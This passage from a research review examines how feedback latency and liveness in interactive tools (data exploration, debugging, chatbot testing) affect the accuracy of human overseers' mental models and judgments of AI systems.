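# How Feedback Latency in Interactive Tools Shapes Overseers' Mental Models of AI Systems

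## Feedback latency, mental models and how both are measured

An overseer is a person who tests, monitors or corrects an AI system and has to judge how it will behave. Much of the work is changing something and waiting to see the effect. For example, an overseer checking a customer-service chatbot before its release might add an instruction forbidding it to promise refunds, send a test message from an imaginary angry customer, and wait for the reply. If the bot promises a refund anyway, the overseer rewords the instruction and tries again. Each test is called a probe. Feedback latency is the time between the overseer's action and the first useful sign of its effect.

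After fifty probes, the overseer has some picture of which instructions the bot follows consistently and which it abandons when a customer pushes. Psychologists call this picture a mental model. Tool designers tend to assume that quicker feedback produces a better one. In *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis*, a guide to building data-analysis tools, Heer and Shneiderman warn that slow responses can limit the range and depth of what an analyst considers, and they ask for tools that keep up with the pace of human thought. That is plausible, but quick feedback might also tempt the overseer to send probes without much thought and become more confident with no better idea of what the bot will do with a real customer. The question is whether faster or more continuous feedback makes an overseer's mental model more accurate, and both "faster" and "accurate" can mean several things.

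### Kinds of delay

A chatbot's reply has a beginning and an end, and the overseer waits for each. Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Time to completion is the wait for the whole answer. The streaming rate, the speed at which the pieces appear on screen, links the two:

time to completion ≈ time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ streaming rate)

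Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, built a chat tool with the time to first token set at 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The tool streamed text at a fixed 25 tokens per second, so the total response time also depended on the length of the answer. A 300-token answer takes 12 seconds to stream at that rate and finishes after about 14, 21 or 32 seconds. For that answer, the longest time to first token is ten times the shortest, but the longest total time is only a little more than twice the shortest.

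Which wait counts as feedback latency depends on what the overseer is testing for. If the bot opens with a refusal, the overseer has the answer within a few words. If a forbidden promise could come in the last sentence, the first token shows only that the system is responding, and the overseer has to wait for the full reply.

Tools also differ in what they show before the computation ends. Blocking feedback shows nothing until the computation has finished. Progressive feedback shows a rough version of the whole result and refines it as the computation continues. Streaming delivers the final answer in order, one piece at a time, so the user cannot see the end early.

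Two more delays, lockouts and refresh intervals, do not depend on how fast the model computes. A lockout is a forced pause between actions, during which the overseer cannot send the next probe even if the result is already on screen. A refresh interval is the time between updates of a monitoring display. If a dashboard updates every ten seconds, an event at a random moment takes five seconds on average to appear, even if the system detects it immediately.

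### Speed and continuity

A tool can be quick without being continuous. The clearest vocabulary for this comes from programming, where "liveness" is the ability to change a program while it runs. Tanimoto, in *A Perspective on the Evolution of Live Programming*, returns to four levels of liveness first published in 1990. Wilcox, Atwood and colleagues (1997), in *Does Continuous Visual Feedback Aid Debugging in Direct-Manipulation Programming Systems?*, give a similar account of them:

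- Level 1: a diagram describes the program, and the user gets no feedback about what the program does.
- Level 2: the user asks for a result and gets it some time later.
- Level 3: the result updates by itself after each edit, as in a spreadsheet.
- Level 4: the program runs all the time, and each edit changes its behavior as it runs. Wilcox and colleagues add that a level 4 system also responds to events other than edits, such as clock ticks and data arriving from sensors.

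An ordinary chat window is at level 2. A tool that reruns twenty saved customer messages whenever the overseer edits the instructions is at level 3, and a monitor on real traffic with settings the overseer can adjust comes close to level 4. Live feedback, meaning feedback that arrives after each change without a request, begins at level 3. Tanimoto later proposed two more levels, at which the tool predicts the programmer's next edits or larger intentions and runs the resulting programs in advance.

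These levels are not tied to particular speeds. The twenty-message tool might take half a minute per update, while a level 2 tool with a "Run" button might respond in a fifth of a second. Researchers who compare an instant live tool with a slow button, as Wilcox and colleagues did for debugging, change both speed and continuity, so they cannot tell which produced the result.

Tanimoto values continuity itself because it helps with credit assignment. When a program starts to misbehave after several edits, the programmer has to work out which edit caused the problem. An overseer who rewords three instructions before running a test has the same difficulty, and automatic reruns after each change would remove it. Tanimoto concedes that running a half-edited program may only distract the programmer, and that a running program can stop matching its latest version. In Scratch, a programming system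 for learners, a user who deletes a game character mid-game and then restores it may find that it no longer works for the rest of that game. Overseers of chatbots can have a similar problem. If they change the instructions halfway through a conversation, the model still reads its earlier replies, which it wrote under the old instructions. Its next reply then reflects both versions, and the overseer may attribute it to the new one alone.

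### Direct manipulation and the two gulfs

Live feedback is one part of direct manipulation, a term that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined for interfaces with three properties. The object of interest stays visible. The user acts on it physically, or with labeled buttons, instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. The operations are quick, small and reversible, and the user sees their effects at once. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) tried to explain why such interfaces feel natural in terms of two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the user wants to do and what the interface lets the user express. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the interface displays and what the user wants to know.

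Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the meter shows only the current level. The operator has to watch it for a while, remember earlier readings and work out the rate mentally. Displaying the rate would remove that work. The gulf exists even if the meter has no delay.

Overseers often need to know how frequently a system does something, while their tool shows them one output at a time. For example, the overseer of a customer-service bot may want to know how often it promises refunds, and to what sort of customer, but the chat window shows only single replies. Cutting the delay from ten seconds to one delivers each reply faster but still leaves the overseer to do the counting. A slower tool that ran two hundred messages and displayed the proportion of failures could easily be more useful.

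Hutchins and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the feeling of directness. They describe an expert user of vi, a text editor with terse typed commands, who felt that deleting a word took no more than thinking of it. The user credited the software for a feeling that came from practice, since the commands were still as remote from ordinary intentions as before. An overseer's sense of being closely in touch with an AI model could also come from practice, so it is weak evidence of an accurate mental model.

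### Response-time guidelines

Designers usually judge speed against three limits that the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen popularized. At about 0.1 seconds, users feel that they, not the computer, caused the outcome, according to Nielsen's site UX Tigers. At about 1 second, they notice the delay and no longer feel they are working directly on the data, but they keep their train of thought. About 10 seconds is the limit for holding their attention on the exchange. According to Nielsen, as reproduced in UChicago Web Dev's *Week 4* course notes, people who wait longer than that want to do something else in the meantime and need an indication of when the computer will finish.

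These figures are rules of thumb. Tan and colleagues treat 1 and 10 seconds as approximate regions in which the experience of waiting changes, and they stress that these regions vary with the kind of task and the user's expectations. Dragging an object needs a response within about 200 milliseconds to feel continuous, while a conversation tolerates a modest pause. The 0.1 second figure is also loose. An article in the Web Performance Calendar describes a 2017 computer mouse experiment by Forch, Franke and colleagues in which participants began to notice delay at anywhere from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. The article presents these results as supporting the rule more than refuting it.

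The response-time limits describe users' comfort and attention, and are little guide to whether their judgments are right. Shneiderman reviewed the early experiments in 1984 and found that frequent users preferred responses in under a second for most tasks and that productivity rose as response times fell. However, error rates rose when responses were either too fast or too slow. Users also adopted the system's pace, which suggests that a very fast tool could do harm by rushing them.

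The cognitive scientist Allen Newell proposed a broader scheme that divides human behavior into time bands by orders of magnitude. According to Middlesex University's *Newell's layers*, neurons fire about once every 10 milliseconds, psychological behavior takes around 1 second, and social behavior takes thousands of seconds or more. Newell argued that cognition is less constrained over longer time spans, according to course notes from Bowdoin College's *Unified Theories of Cognition*. The bands are also rough, but they help explain why the 0.1 second rule does not transfer easily to oversight. Seeing a slider and a picture move together is a matter of perception and takes a fraction of a second. Working out how a chatbot treats angry customers can take an afternoon, long enough for the overseer's goals, notes and prior beliefs to affect the conclusion.

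### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, used to explain and predict what the system does. It may be incomplete or wrong. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, gives an example of a harmful error. Programmers use a .gitignore file to list files that their version-control software should skip. A programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the listed files may let it send secrets to an outside company.

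Researchers commonly distinguish functional mental models, which cover what a system does and how to use it, from structural ones, which cover how it works inside. An overseer with a good functional model of the customer-service bot knows that it gives in after the third complaint. One with a good structural model might know that a second program screens each reply for the word "refund", and could work out that a promise of "your money back" would get through. Correct structural knowledge can therefore help an overseer predict what the system will do in cases nobody has tried. Most probing in a chat window builds functional models, because the overseer sees only inputs and outputs.

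### Measures of understanding

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Sanchez and colleagues list the methods researchers use to draw it out: interviews, thinking aloud, asking people to teach the system to someone else, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawing, and card sorting. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which they see as a main reason results are hard to compare. Studies of feedback speed also measure behavior and opinion. The table lists the measures that matter most for latency.

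| Measure | What researchers record | Does it measure accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting unseen behavior | How often a person correctly says what the system will do with new inputs | Yes |
| Calibration | How well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers | It measures the accuracy of the confidence |
| Faults found | How many known faults a person identifies or corrects | Partly |
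| Coverage | How much of the data, or of the possible inputs, a person explores | No |
| Number of insights | How many observations a person reports | Only if someone checks whether they are true |
| Ratings | How satisfied, confident or well informed a person feels | No |

Prediction tasks come closest to measuring what an overseer needs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defense research agency DARPA, recommends having people predict an AI system's decisions and interviewing them afterwards as a promising way to study mental models. The test inputs have to be new, so that people can't answer from memory, and they have to be varied. If the bot behaves well on nine test messages out of ten, someone who always predicts good behavior scores 90% without having learned anything about the tenth.

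Measuring calibration requires a prediction test because it compares an overseer's stated confidence with their accuracy. Suppose an overseer makes twenty yes-or-no predictions at 90% confidence and gets twelve right. The overseer is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A colleague who guesses at random, claims 50% confidence and gets ten right is perfectly calibrated despite knowing nothing about the system. The Brier score reflects both calibration and accuracy. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability that a prediction is right and *o* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. The overconfident overseer scores 0.33 and the random guesser 0.25. An overseer who claimed 90% confidence and got eighteen right would score 0.09.

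Fault counts look objective, and researchers who plant the faults at least know how many there are. Wilcox and colleagues counted faults that people identified, meaning that they changed the faulty formula, separately from faults that they corrected. This is a useful precaution because someone can change the right formula without knowing what is wrong with it. People can also correct a fault by trial and error with equally little understanding. Coverage, or how broadly people explore a dataset, is a less direct measure of how accurate their mental models are. In an experiment that Tan and colleagues cite, an extra 500 milliseconds per action reduced coverage, but that result alone doesn't show whether people believed anything false about the data. Ratings are less direct still, though they are the easiest to collect.

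### Whether a better mental model improves oversight

Interest in mental models rests on the assumption that people who understand a system catch more of its mistakes. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with an AI writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and randomly assigned half to watch a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model produces suggestions and the software filters them before showing any. Everyone then had 15 minutes, with 5 more on request, to write a cover letter. Pressing Tab brought up to five suggested continuations, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

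People who watched the longer video did better on questions about the assistant's inner workings. However, their letters contained more errors per word than the other group's, a moderate difference (0.67 standard deviations), and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted overall or how much they edited them, and raters judged the letters equal in relevance, flow and tone. The structural group found the assistant easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect overtrust. The explanation may have made the assistant seem competent, so people were less careful.

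This result supports only tentative conclusions. The sample is small, and the researchers found the opposite in their eight-person pilot, where faulty suggestions made up 22% of those accepted in the functional group and 11% in the structural group. Two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. A check found that native language did not influence the acceptance of faulty suggestions, but a native speaker's advantage seems most likely to show in the errors left in the finished letter. Structural knowledge also may not have been relevant to the task, since knowing that software filters a model's suggestions doesn't help people spot a verb that disagrees with its subject. The experiment shows that structural knowledge does not automatically make people vigilant, but it did not test people whose knowledge could help them locate errors.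 Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it became unsafe.

This study did not vary latency, but it is relevant to the case for fast feedback. That case needs evidence that faster feedback improves the overseer's mental model, and separate evidence that the improved model leads the overseer to catch more errors.

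### Fixed time and a fixed number of probes

Delay can affect learning in two quite different ways, and which one an experiment detects depends on what the researchers hold constant. Suppose an overseer has a fixed amount of time *T*, needs *a* seconds to read each result and prepare the next probe, and waits *L* seconds for feedback. The number of probes is then roughly

*n* = *T* ÷ (*a* + *L*)

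In half an hour, someone who spends 20 seconds working on each probe can make about 88 probes if the latency is half a second, 60 if it is ten seconds, and about 22 if it is a minute. The number falls much more steeply when each probe takes less work. Someone who needs only 2 seconds to move a slider and look at the result can make 720 probes at half a second of latency and 150 at ten seconds. When time is fixed, faster feedback can therefore produce more learning even if each probe teaches the same amount, because it allows more probes. In a study by Wilcox and colleagues that allowed 15 minutes per program, participants made 501 changes with live feedback and 244 with delayed feedback.

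The formula treats *a* as constant, but it probably varies. If users adopt the system's pace, as Shneiderman reported, a quick tool shortens their thinking time as well as their waiting time. Some people will also plan their next probe while they wait, so part of the delay doesn't slow them down.

If the overseer has exactly twenty probes, because each run is expensive or because the experimenter set that limit, delay can only change what the overseer learns from each one. It could increase or decrease that learning. During a long wait, people may forget what they expected to see or drift off to another task, but they may also choose each probe more carefully because it takes longer. An experiment with a fixed number of probes isolates these effects. An experiment with fixed time mixes them with the effect of faster feedback allowing more probes, unless the researchers also report how many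 probes people made and what they learned per probe.

Working overseers often have neither limit in a strict form, and stop testing when they feel they know enough. If quick feedback raises an overseer's confidence faster than it raises accuracy, an overseer with a faster tool could stop sooner and test less than a colleague who had to wait.

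## Half a second of delay in exploring data

An analyst who opens an unfamiliar dataset is in a similar position to an overseer with a new chatbot. With no fixed question, both try things, notice patterns, and stop when there seems to be nothing more to find. Liu and Heer, in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, tested how an extra half second of delay affects this kind of work. They had 16 people with experience of tools such as Excel and Tableau explore two datasets for up to 30 minutes each. One held 4.5 million check-ins from Brightkite, a location-sharing service, and the other 140 million records of US domestic flights. In one of each participant's two sessions, the researchers added 500 milliseconds to the main operations without telling the participant. Half the participants had the delay in their first session and half in their second.

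The software displayed each dataset as a set of linked charts. The operation most sensitive to delay was brushing, moving the mouse over part of one chart to highlight the matching records in all the others. For example, sweeping the mouse along a chart of airlines shows how the pattern of late arrivals differs between airlines.

| Operation | Normal latency | With added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing | 20 ms | 520 ms |
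| Selecting (clicking on part of a chart) | 20 ms | 520 ms |
| Panning | 100 ms | 600 ms |
| Zooming | 1,000 ms | 1,500 ms |

Liu and Heer had first tried adding a full second, but people in their pilot found the tool unusable, especially for brushing.

### Less exploration and fewer remarks

With the delay, participants moved the mouse less, brushed less often and made fewer brushes in a row. They also loaded fewer distinct blocks of data, so they covered less of the dataset. Part of the drop in coverage may have occurred because the delayed tool discarded brushes that arrived faster than it could process them. But the researchers logged attempted brushes separately from completed ones, and the attempts fell too. Shorter sessions don't explain the drop in activity, because most participants used nearly all of their 30 minutes in both conditions.

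To find out what participants were learning, Liu and Heer had them think aloud and categorized their remarks. An observation was something visible in a single state of the charts, such as a rise in check-ins after lunch. A generalization drew on several states, for instance that most airlines fly a steady number of flights from month to month. A hypothesis was a conjecture about the data. All three became less frequent with the delay. The drop was mainly in remarks that combined several charts, and remarks about a single chart showed no significant change. This fits the drop in brushing, since users of this tool relate charts to one another by brushing.

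Participants were poor judges of the delay and its effects. Six of the 16 reported no difference in responsiveness between their two sessions, and 15 thought the delay had not influenced what they did. An overseer may therefore sincerely say that a testing tool is fast enough and still explore less than they would with a faster one.

### Why brushing suffered more than zooming

The same 500 milliseconds had no significant effect on how often people tried to zoom or pan. Liu and Heer explain this partly by perception. When updates arrive within about 100 milliseconds of each other, they blend into a single moving picture, and one participant compared brushing at full speed to "a nice movie". At 520 milliseconds, users see separate images that they have to remember and compare. Zooming already took a second, so it never looked continuous. Another possible explanation is that the delay made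 brushing 26 times slower but zooming only one and a half times slower. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because every operation received the same delay. Panning may have been unaffected because the background map still moved immediately and only the data on top of it came late.

The logarithmic-scale switch and the color slider had no added delay because they changed how the charts looked without fetching data. In the delayed sessions, participants tended to move toward long runs of color adjustments, although the overall increase in slider use was not significant. If the tendency is real, it is slightly worrying, because people who avoid slow controls may drift toward whatever responds quickly, whether or not it is informative. The overseer of a slow chatbot might likewise sort and reread old replies instead of sending new messages.

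### After the delay is gone

People who had the delay in their first session made fewer observations and generalizations in their second, even though the tool was then running at full speed. Liu and Heer interpret this as a lasting effect of early exposure to delay. This is their weakest result. In this design, testing for a lasting effect means comparing the eight people who had the delay first with the eight who had it second, so the difference could also be due to one group being more talkative. The result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and there was no matching effect in the logs of completed operations.

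A far larger experiment makes the idea more believable. Google deliberately slowed its search results for some users, and Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reported that delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced daily searches per person by 0.2% to 0.6%. For the 400 millisecond delay, the reduction grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, the same people still searched 0.21% less than the comparison group.

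That is about two searches in every thousand, which matters to Google but would be too small to notice in one overseer's work. It also isn't clear that the missing searches were useful. Brutlag treats more searching as a sign of satisfaction, but someone who gets a good answer the first time has no reason to search again. The result does support the idea that people can form habits around a tool's speed and keep them for weeks. A team that learned to test sparingly on a slow system might keep doing so after the system gets faster.

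### Progressive and blocking feedback

Running a fresh test on an AI model usually takes seconds, so delays of that length are more relevant to much of an overseer's work. Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues (2016), in *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis*, asked whether a quick rough answer can make up for a slow exact one. Their 24 participants were students, most of them halfway through an introductory data science course. Each explored three datasets, about cars, wines and the US census, for up to 12 minutes each and under a different kind of display each time:

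- The instantaneous display showed the exact result after about 0.13 seconds.
- The blocking display showed a loading animation for 6 or 12 seconds and then the exact result.
- The progressive display almost immediately showed an estimate from the first tenth of the data, with a margin of error, and refined it in steps until it was exact after the same 6 or 12 seconds.

Half the participants had the 6 second delay and half the 12 second one. The researchers again counted what people said while thinking aloud.

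| Average per minute | Instantaneous | Progressive | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights reported | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Share of all possible charts viewed | 1.55% | 1.31% | 0.85% |
| Brushing actions | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

People had over a quarter fewer insights with the blocking display than with the instantaneous one. The progressive display recovered most of that loss, even though the exact answer took just as long to arrive. Its remaining difference from the instantaneous display was not significant for insights or charts viewed, but with 24 participants the study could easily have missed a modest real difference, so "nearly as good" is a fairer description than "equal". But people brushed less than half as often with progressive results as with instantaneous ones, which agrees with Liu and Heer's finding that brushing is unusually sensitive to delay. Doubling the wait from 6 to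 12 seconds made no reliable difference, though that comparison was between two groups of only 12.

A rough answer does nearly as well because a user who creates a chart often wants to know something coarse, such as whether two categories are about the same size, and a tenth of the data can be enough to tell. The early picture also shows when a chart is going to be uninteresting. Participants moved on early more often with the progressive display, waiting for the final result after 46% of their actions, compared with 56% with the blocking display. When they did wait, they could think about the partial result, and some held back their conclusions while the margin of error was wide.

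An overseer could have the same kind of display for a batch of tests. Suppose a tool sends 200 messages to a customer-service bot and shows a running estimate of how often it wrongly promises a refund. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points after 20 messages and 2 points after all 200. The overseer can see from the early estimate that a new instruction has failed completely, but it is little use for rare failures. If the bot misbehaves 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 messages contain no failures. Zgraggen and colleagues warn similarly about outliers and small subgroups. The messages also need to be in random order, as the data were in the experiment, or the early estimate will describe only the kind of customer that happens to come first.

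The success of progressive charts says little about streamed replies, which give no early view of the whole answer.

A few participants saw some good in the blocking display. One used the wait to think up hypotheses, and said that without it "you could just randomly mess around with the data". This resembles the puzzle experiments, in which people planned more when moves took more time or effort. Another participant felt more confident in the slow results because there was "lots of data behind it", but every dataset had 10,000 records and the researchers had inserted the wait. This is only one comment, but it shows that delay can raise confidence for no good reason, so speed isn't the only possible cause of overconfidence.

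### Delay in easy and difficult searches

In *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, Battle, Crouser and colleagues found much weaker effects of delay, even with waits of many seconds. They asked online workers to find a picture of a dinosaur in a grid of 400 pictures, nearly all of birds, by panning around a window that showed about 1% of the grid at a time. The grid contained two dinosaurs. Pictures on the way to one appeared at once, while pictures on the way to the other had a maximum delay of 0, 2.5, 7, 10 or 14 seconds, depending on the group. If people avoid delay, they should find the dinosaur on the undelayed path first.

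The length of the delay made no significant difference to which dinosaur participants found first when they had no hint about where to look, or when they knew which half of the grid to search. A clear effect appeared only when they knew that the target lay directly to the left or directly to the right. In that version, 19 of 20 people in the 14-second group found the fast dinosaur first, compared with 10 of 21 in the group with no delay. Battle and colleagues conclude that delay matters more in easier tasks. But when they repeated the easy version with delays spread evenly between 0 and 14 seconds, the effect was gradual and not significant at the 5% level. They had also found no effect in pilot studies with delays of around 500 milliseconds.

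The two experiments overlap only partly, so this result may not contradict Liu and Heer. Battle and colleagues let people only pan, and half a second of delay did not significantly affect panning in Liu and Heer's experiment either. Participants could also keep moving while pictures loaded. The easy task made the delay much easier to notice, because people had just two directions to compare. Someone exploring the grid without a hint had little chance of working out that one region was slower, so the lack of an effect may not mean that the delay was harmless. The experiment measured which target people reached first, which doesn't show what they understood.

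For oversight, the experiment is mainly a reason not to treat half a second as a universal threshold. An overseer checking whether a bot refuses a particular request has an easy task with obvious alternatives, and may well pick the quickest check. An overseer trying to understand why the bot refuses some angry customers and not others has a harder task, and a few seconds' delay per reply could matter less than not knowing what to try next.

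### More insights and true insights

So far, the evidence for speed is that people say more about the data. Neither Liu and Heer nor Zgraggen and colleagues checked whether what people said was true. Liu and Heer told participants they did not have to verify their findings.

There is a statistical reason to expect trouble. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, point out that interactive tools let people test a large number of hypotheses with a few clicks, which makes false discoveries more likely. If each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a convincing pattern out of noise, the chance of meeting at least one such pattern in *k* independent comparisons is

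1 − 0.95^*k*

If each comparison independently has a 5% chance of showing a pattern by accident, the chance of finding at least one accidental pattern is 40% for ten comparisons and 79% for thirty. A faster tool lets people make more comparisons in the same time, so they should find more accidental patterns along with the real ones.

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people report false insights, using artificial datasets in which the researchers knew which relationships were real. More than 60% of the insights reported were false. Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the experiment in full. The participants were 28 students who had all taken introductory statistics. Each spent up to 15 minutes with data about a fictional shopping site or a fictional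 sleep study and was told to write down "any reliable observations" about the wider population of customers or patients. They wrote down 155 observations that the researchers could score.

Nearly all the mistakes were claims that an effect existed when it did not. The averages per person work out to 119 claims that there was an effect, 91 of them false, and 36 claims that there was no effect, one of them false. Participants who rated their statistical background more highly were no more accurate.

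The 60% figure depends heavily on the setup. The shopping data had 12 attributes, such as age and income, and the researchers paired them off so that each was related to exactly one other. Only six of the 66 possible pairs were therefore related, so a person who guessed at random that two attributes were related would be wrong about 91% of the time. In data with more real relationships, the same people would presumably have made fewer false claims. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) also object that the tool did not display uncertainty and that participants had no reason to prefer a few sound insights to a long list of doubtful ones. They cite an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions with the data tool Tableau and were wrong at most 25% of the time.

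Sarma and colleagues ran an experiment that paid participants for good decisions. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at once, each showing the profits of 20 stores in a different region, and judged which regions were profitable on average. Those who saw only the individual data points did worse than a standard statistical test that does not correct for multiple comparisons. Those who also saw the uncertainty drawn on the graph did better than that test, but worse than a procedure designed to limit false discoveries. Changing what a tool displays can therefore affect accuracy even when its speed stays the same.

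None of these accuracy experiments varied latency, so we can't tell from them whether faster feedback raises the share of false insights. The answer could determine whether a faster tool produces more true insights. In the comparison of displays by Zgraggen and colleagues, 12 minutes of exploration yielded about 17.7 insights with instantaneous results and 12.8 with blocking ones. If, for illustration, 60% were false in both cases, the faster tool would give about 7 true insights instead of 5, and nearly 11 false ones instead of 8. If speed also made people careless, so that 71% of their insights with the faster tool were false, it would give about 5 true insights, the same as the slower tool, and about 13 false ones.

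The real share of wrong remarks in that experiment was probably well below 60%. Zgraggen and colleagues counted remarks such as "France produces more wines than the US", which describe the data on the screen and are hard to get wrong. The later experiment scored only claims about a wider population, where chance differences in a sample of 300 or 1,000 people can mislead. Liu and Heer's participants were probably also wrong less often than 60% of the time, because they were mostly describing patterns in millions of records.

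### From datasets to model behavior

An overseer does both kinds of work. Reading through 5,000 logged conversations to see what a bot did last month is description. A responsive tool for filtering and linking the conversations should help with this, as Liu and Heer found, by leading the overseer to look at more of the log and relate more parts of it to each other. Predicting what the bot will do with next month's customers is a claim about a wider population, so the extra patterns the overseer finds need checking. If the overseer compares refund promises across 20 types of customer, and the bot treats them all alike, about one type will stand out at the 5% level by chance. A quick tool makes it easy to find that type and build a theory around it.

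Zgraggen's thesis compares several ways of checking such patterns. When the researchers ran statistical tests on the same data that had suggested the insights, 11% of the effects that passed were false. Testing on a fresh dataset reduced this to about 5%, as did testing on the original data while correcting for every comparison that participants had made but not reported. The researchers had to reconstruct these 620 comparisons, about 22 per person, from screen recordings, eye tracking and interviews, which is too much work for overseers to do routinely.

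Zgraggen notes that analysts often can't get fresh data, because it would mean another survey or medical trial, but the overseer of a chatbot can send new messages. Speed could directly improve accuracy here. Running two hundred new messages one after another takes 33 minutes at ten seconds each, and just over three minutes at one second each. It is less certain that people would use the time this way. In the 2018 experiment, only about a quarter of the participants ever mentioned wanting to verify an insight with a statistical test.

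## Debugging with instant and delayed feedback

When people explore data, researchers often can't tell which of the resulting conclusions are true. Debugging is easier to score, because researchers can plant known faults in a program and count how many of them people fix. It also resembles oversight, because a programmer sees a program misbehave, guesses at the cause, changes something and looks at the result, much like an overseer who rewords a chatbot's instructions after a bad reply.

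### Two programs and a 90 second wait

The 1997 experiment by Wilcox and colleagues used Forms/3, a research programming language that works like a spreadsheet. The programmer gives each cell a formula, and whenever a formula changes, the system immediately recalculates every value that depends on it. For the delayed version, the researchers replaced the automatic recalculation with a "compile" button. Each press started a 90-second wait, to simulate the time needed to compile a program and set up and run a test. All the values then stayed on screen until the next formula change erased them.

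The participants were 29 students in a senior operating systems course. Each spent 15 minutes debugging each of two programs. The LED program had seven bugs and drew a digit from line segments, like a digital clock. The Lock program had five bugs. It used a variant of the quadratic formula to compute two codes from a social security number, then compared them with the codes a visitor had typed in. Each participant had live feedback on one program and delayed feedback on the other, assigned at random.

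People corrected nearly the same number of bugs with delayed feedback as with live feedback, even though the delay severely limited how often they could test their changes. Each delayed run took 90 seconds, so they could make at most ten in a 15-minute session, while people with live feedback saw the effect of every edit.

| | Live | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs identified, both programs | 80.4% | 74.9% |
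| Bugs corrected, both programs | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Bugs corrected, LED | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| Bugs corrected, Lock | 70.7% | 58.6% |
| Edits per person on each program | 17.3 | 8.4 |

People with live feedback corrected significantly more bugs in the Lock program. They corrected slightly fewer in the LED program, but neither that difference nor the overall differences in accuracy were significant. With only 29 participants, the experiment could have missed a real overall difference of several percentage points.

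Live feedback doubled the number of edits but added almost no correct repairs. People fixed about one bug for every five edits with live feedback, and one for every two or three with delayed feedback. The extra edits may still have been useful, since an edit that takes no effort can be a sensible way to test a guess, but the number of edits was a poor guide to progress. With live feedback, people also started editing about a minute earlier and more often made several edits in quick succession.

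An overseer who reruns a large batch of test messages after each change may well wait 90 seconds for the result. This experiment suggests that the wait might do less harm than the reduced number of runs implies, provided each run gives a lot of information. In the delayed version of Forms/3, for example, a single run displayed every value in the program. A 90 second wait for one chatbot reply would be much worse, because the overseer would learn far less from it.

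### Why live feedback helped with only one program

Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the results may have been opposite because one program was graphical and the other mathematical. Rein, Ramson and colleagues (2024), in *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?*, offer a more specific explanation. In the LED program, a wrong line segment appeared right next to the formula that drew it, so people could check most formulas individually. In the Lock program, people saw a wrong final answer and had to trace it back through several intermediate results that were hard to judge by eye. Live feedback may be more useful for this kind of tracing, because the programmer can change one step and immediately see the effect on later steps.

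Overseers face both kinds of problem. If a customer-service bot greets people too casually, the cause is probably an instruction about tone, and one slow test is enough to check a fix. If the bot promises a refund because it misread an order record three steps earlier, the overseer has to trace the error back, and quick experiments at each step could help.

Practice is another possible explanation. None of the participants had programmed in Forms/3 before the experiment, and they all debugged the LED program first, so they had more experience with it by the time they reached the Lock program. Live feedback may be more useful to people who know the tool.

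Haste could also be involved. On the LED program, where live feedback didn't help, people spent 16 seconds on each edit with live feedback and 36 seconds with delayed feedback. On the Lock program, where live feedback did help, they spent 19 seconds per edit either way. We would expect this pattern if fast tools do harm by rushing people, but two programs are thin evidence. The logged times also cover only the period when a formula was open for editing, not any thinking beforehand.

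Wilcox and colleagues report a significant benefit for weaker debuggers too, but the statistics behind it are doubtful. Fourteen people failed to correct more than half the bugs in at least one program. Of these, six did well only with live feedback, two did well only with delayed feedback, and six did badly both times. The reported test compares the two who did well only with delayed feedback against the other twelve, so it in effect counts the six who did badly both times as evidence for live feedback. A fairer test would compare only the six who did well with live feedback against the two who did well with delayed feedback, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 29% of the time.

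People who were doing badly in the experiment stayed active slightly longer with live feedback than with delayed feedback. In the sessions where people corrected half the bugs or fewer, they had made 61% of their edits by the ten-minute mark with live feedback and 69% with delayed feedback. This comparison covers only 20 sessions, but it is some evidence against the worry that fast feedback makes people satisfied too early.

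### Finding bugs while writing the program

In *How Live Coding Affects Developers' Coding Behavior* (2014), Krämer, Kurz and colleagues studied developers who were writing new programs and debugging their own mistakes. Ten developers in two groups wrote three JavaScript programs. One group's editor showed the values of variables and whether conditions were true beside each line of code, and updated this display well under a second after every keystroke. The other group used the same editor without this display. Both groups had an ordinary debugger and immediate warnings about syntax errors.

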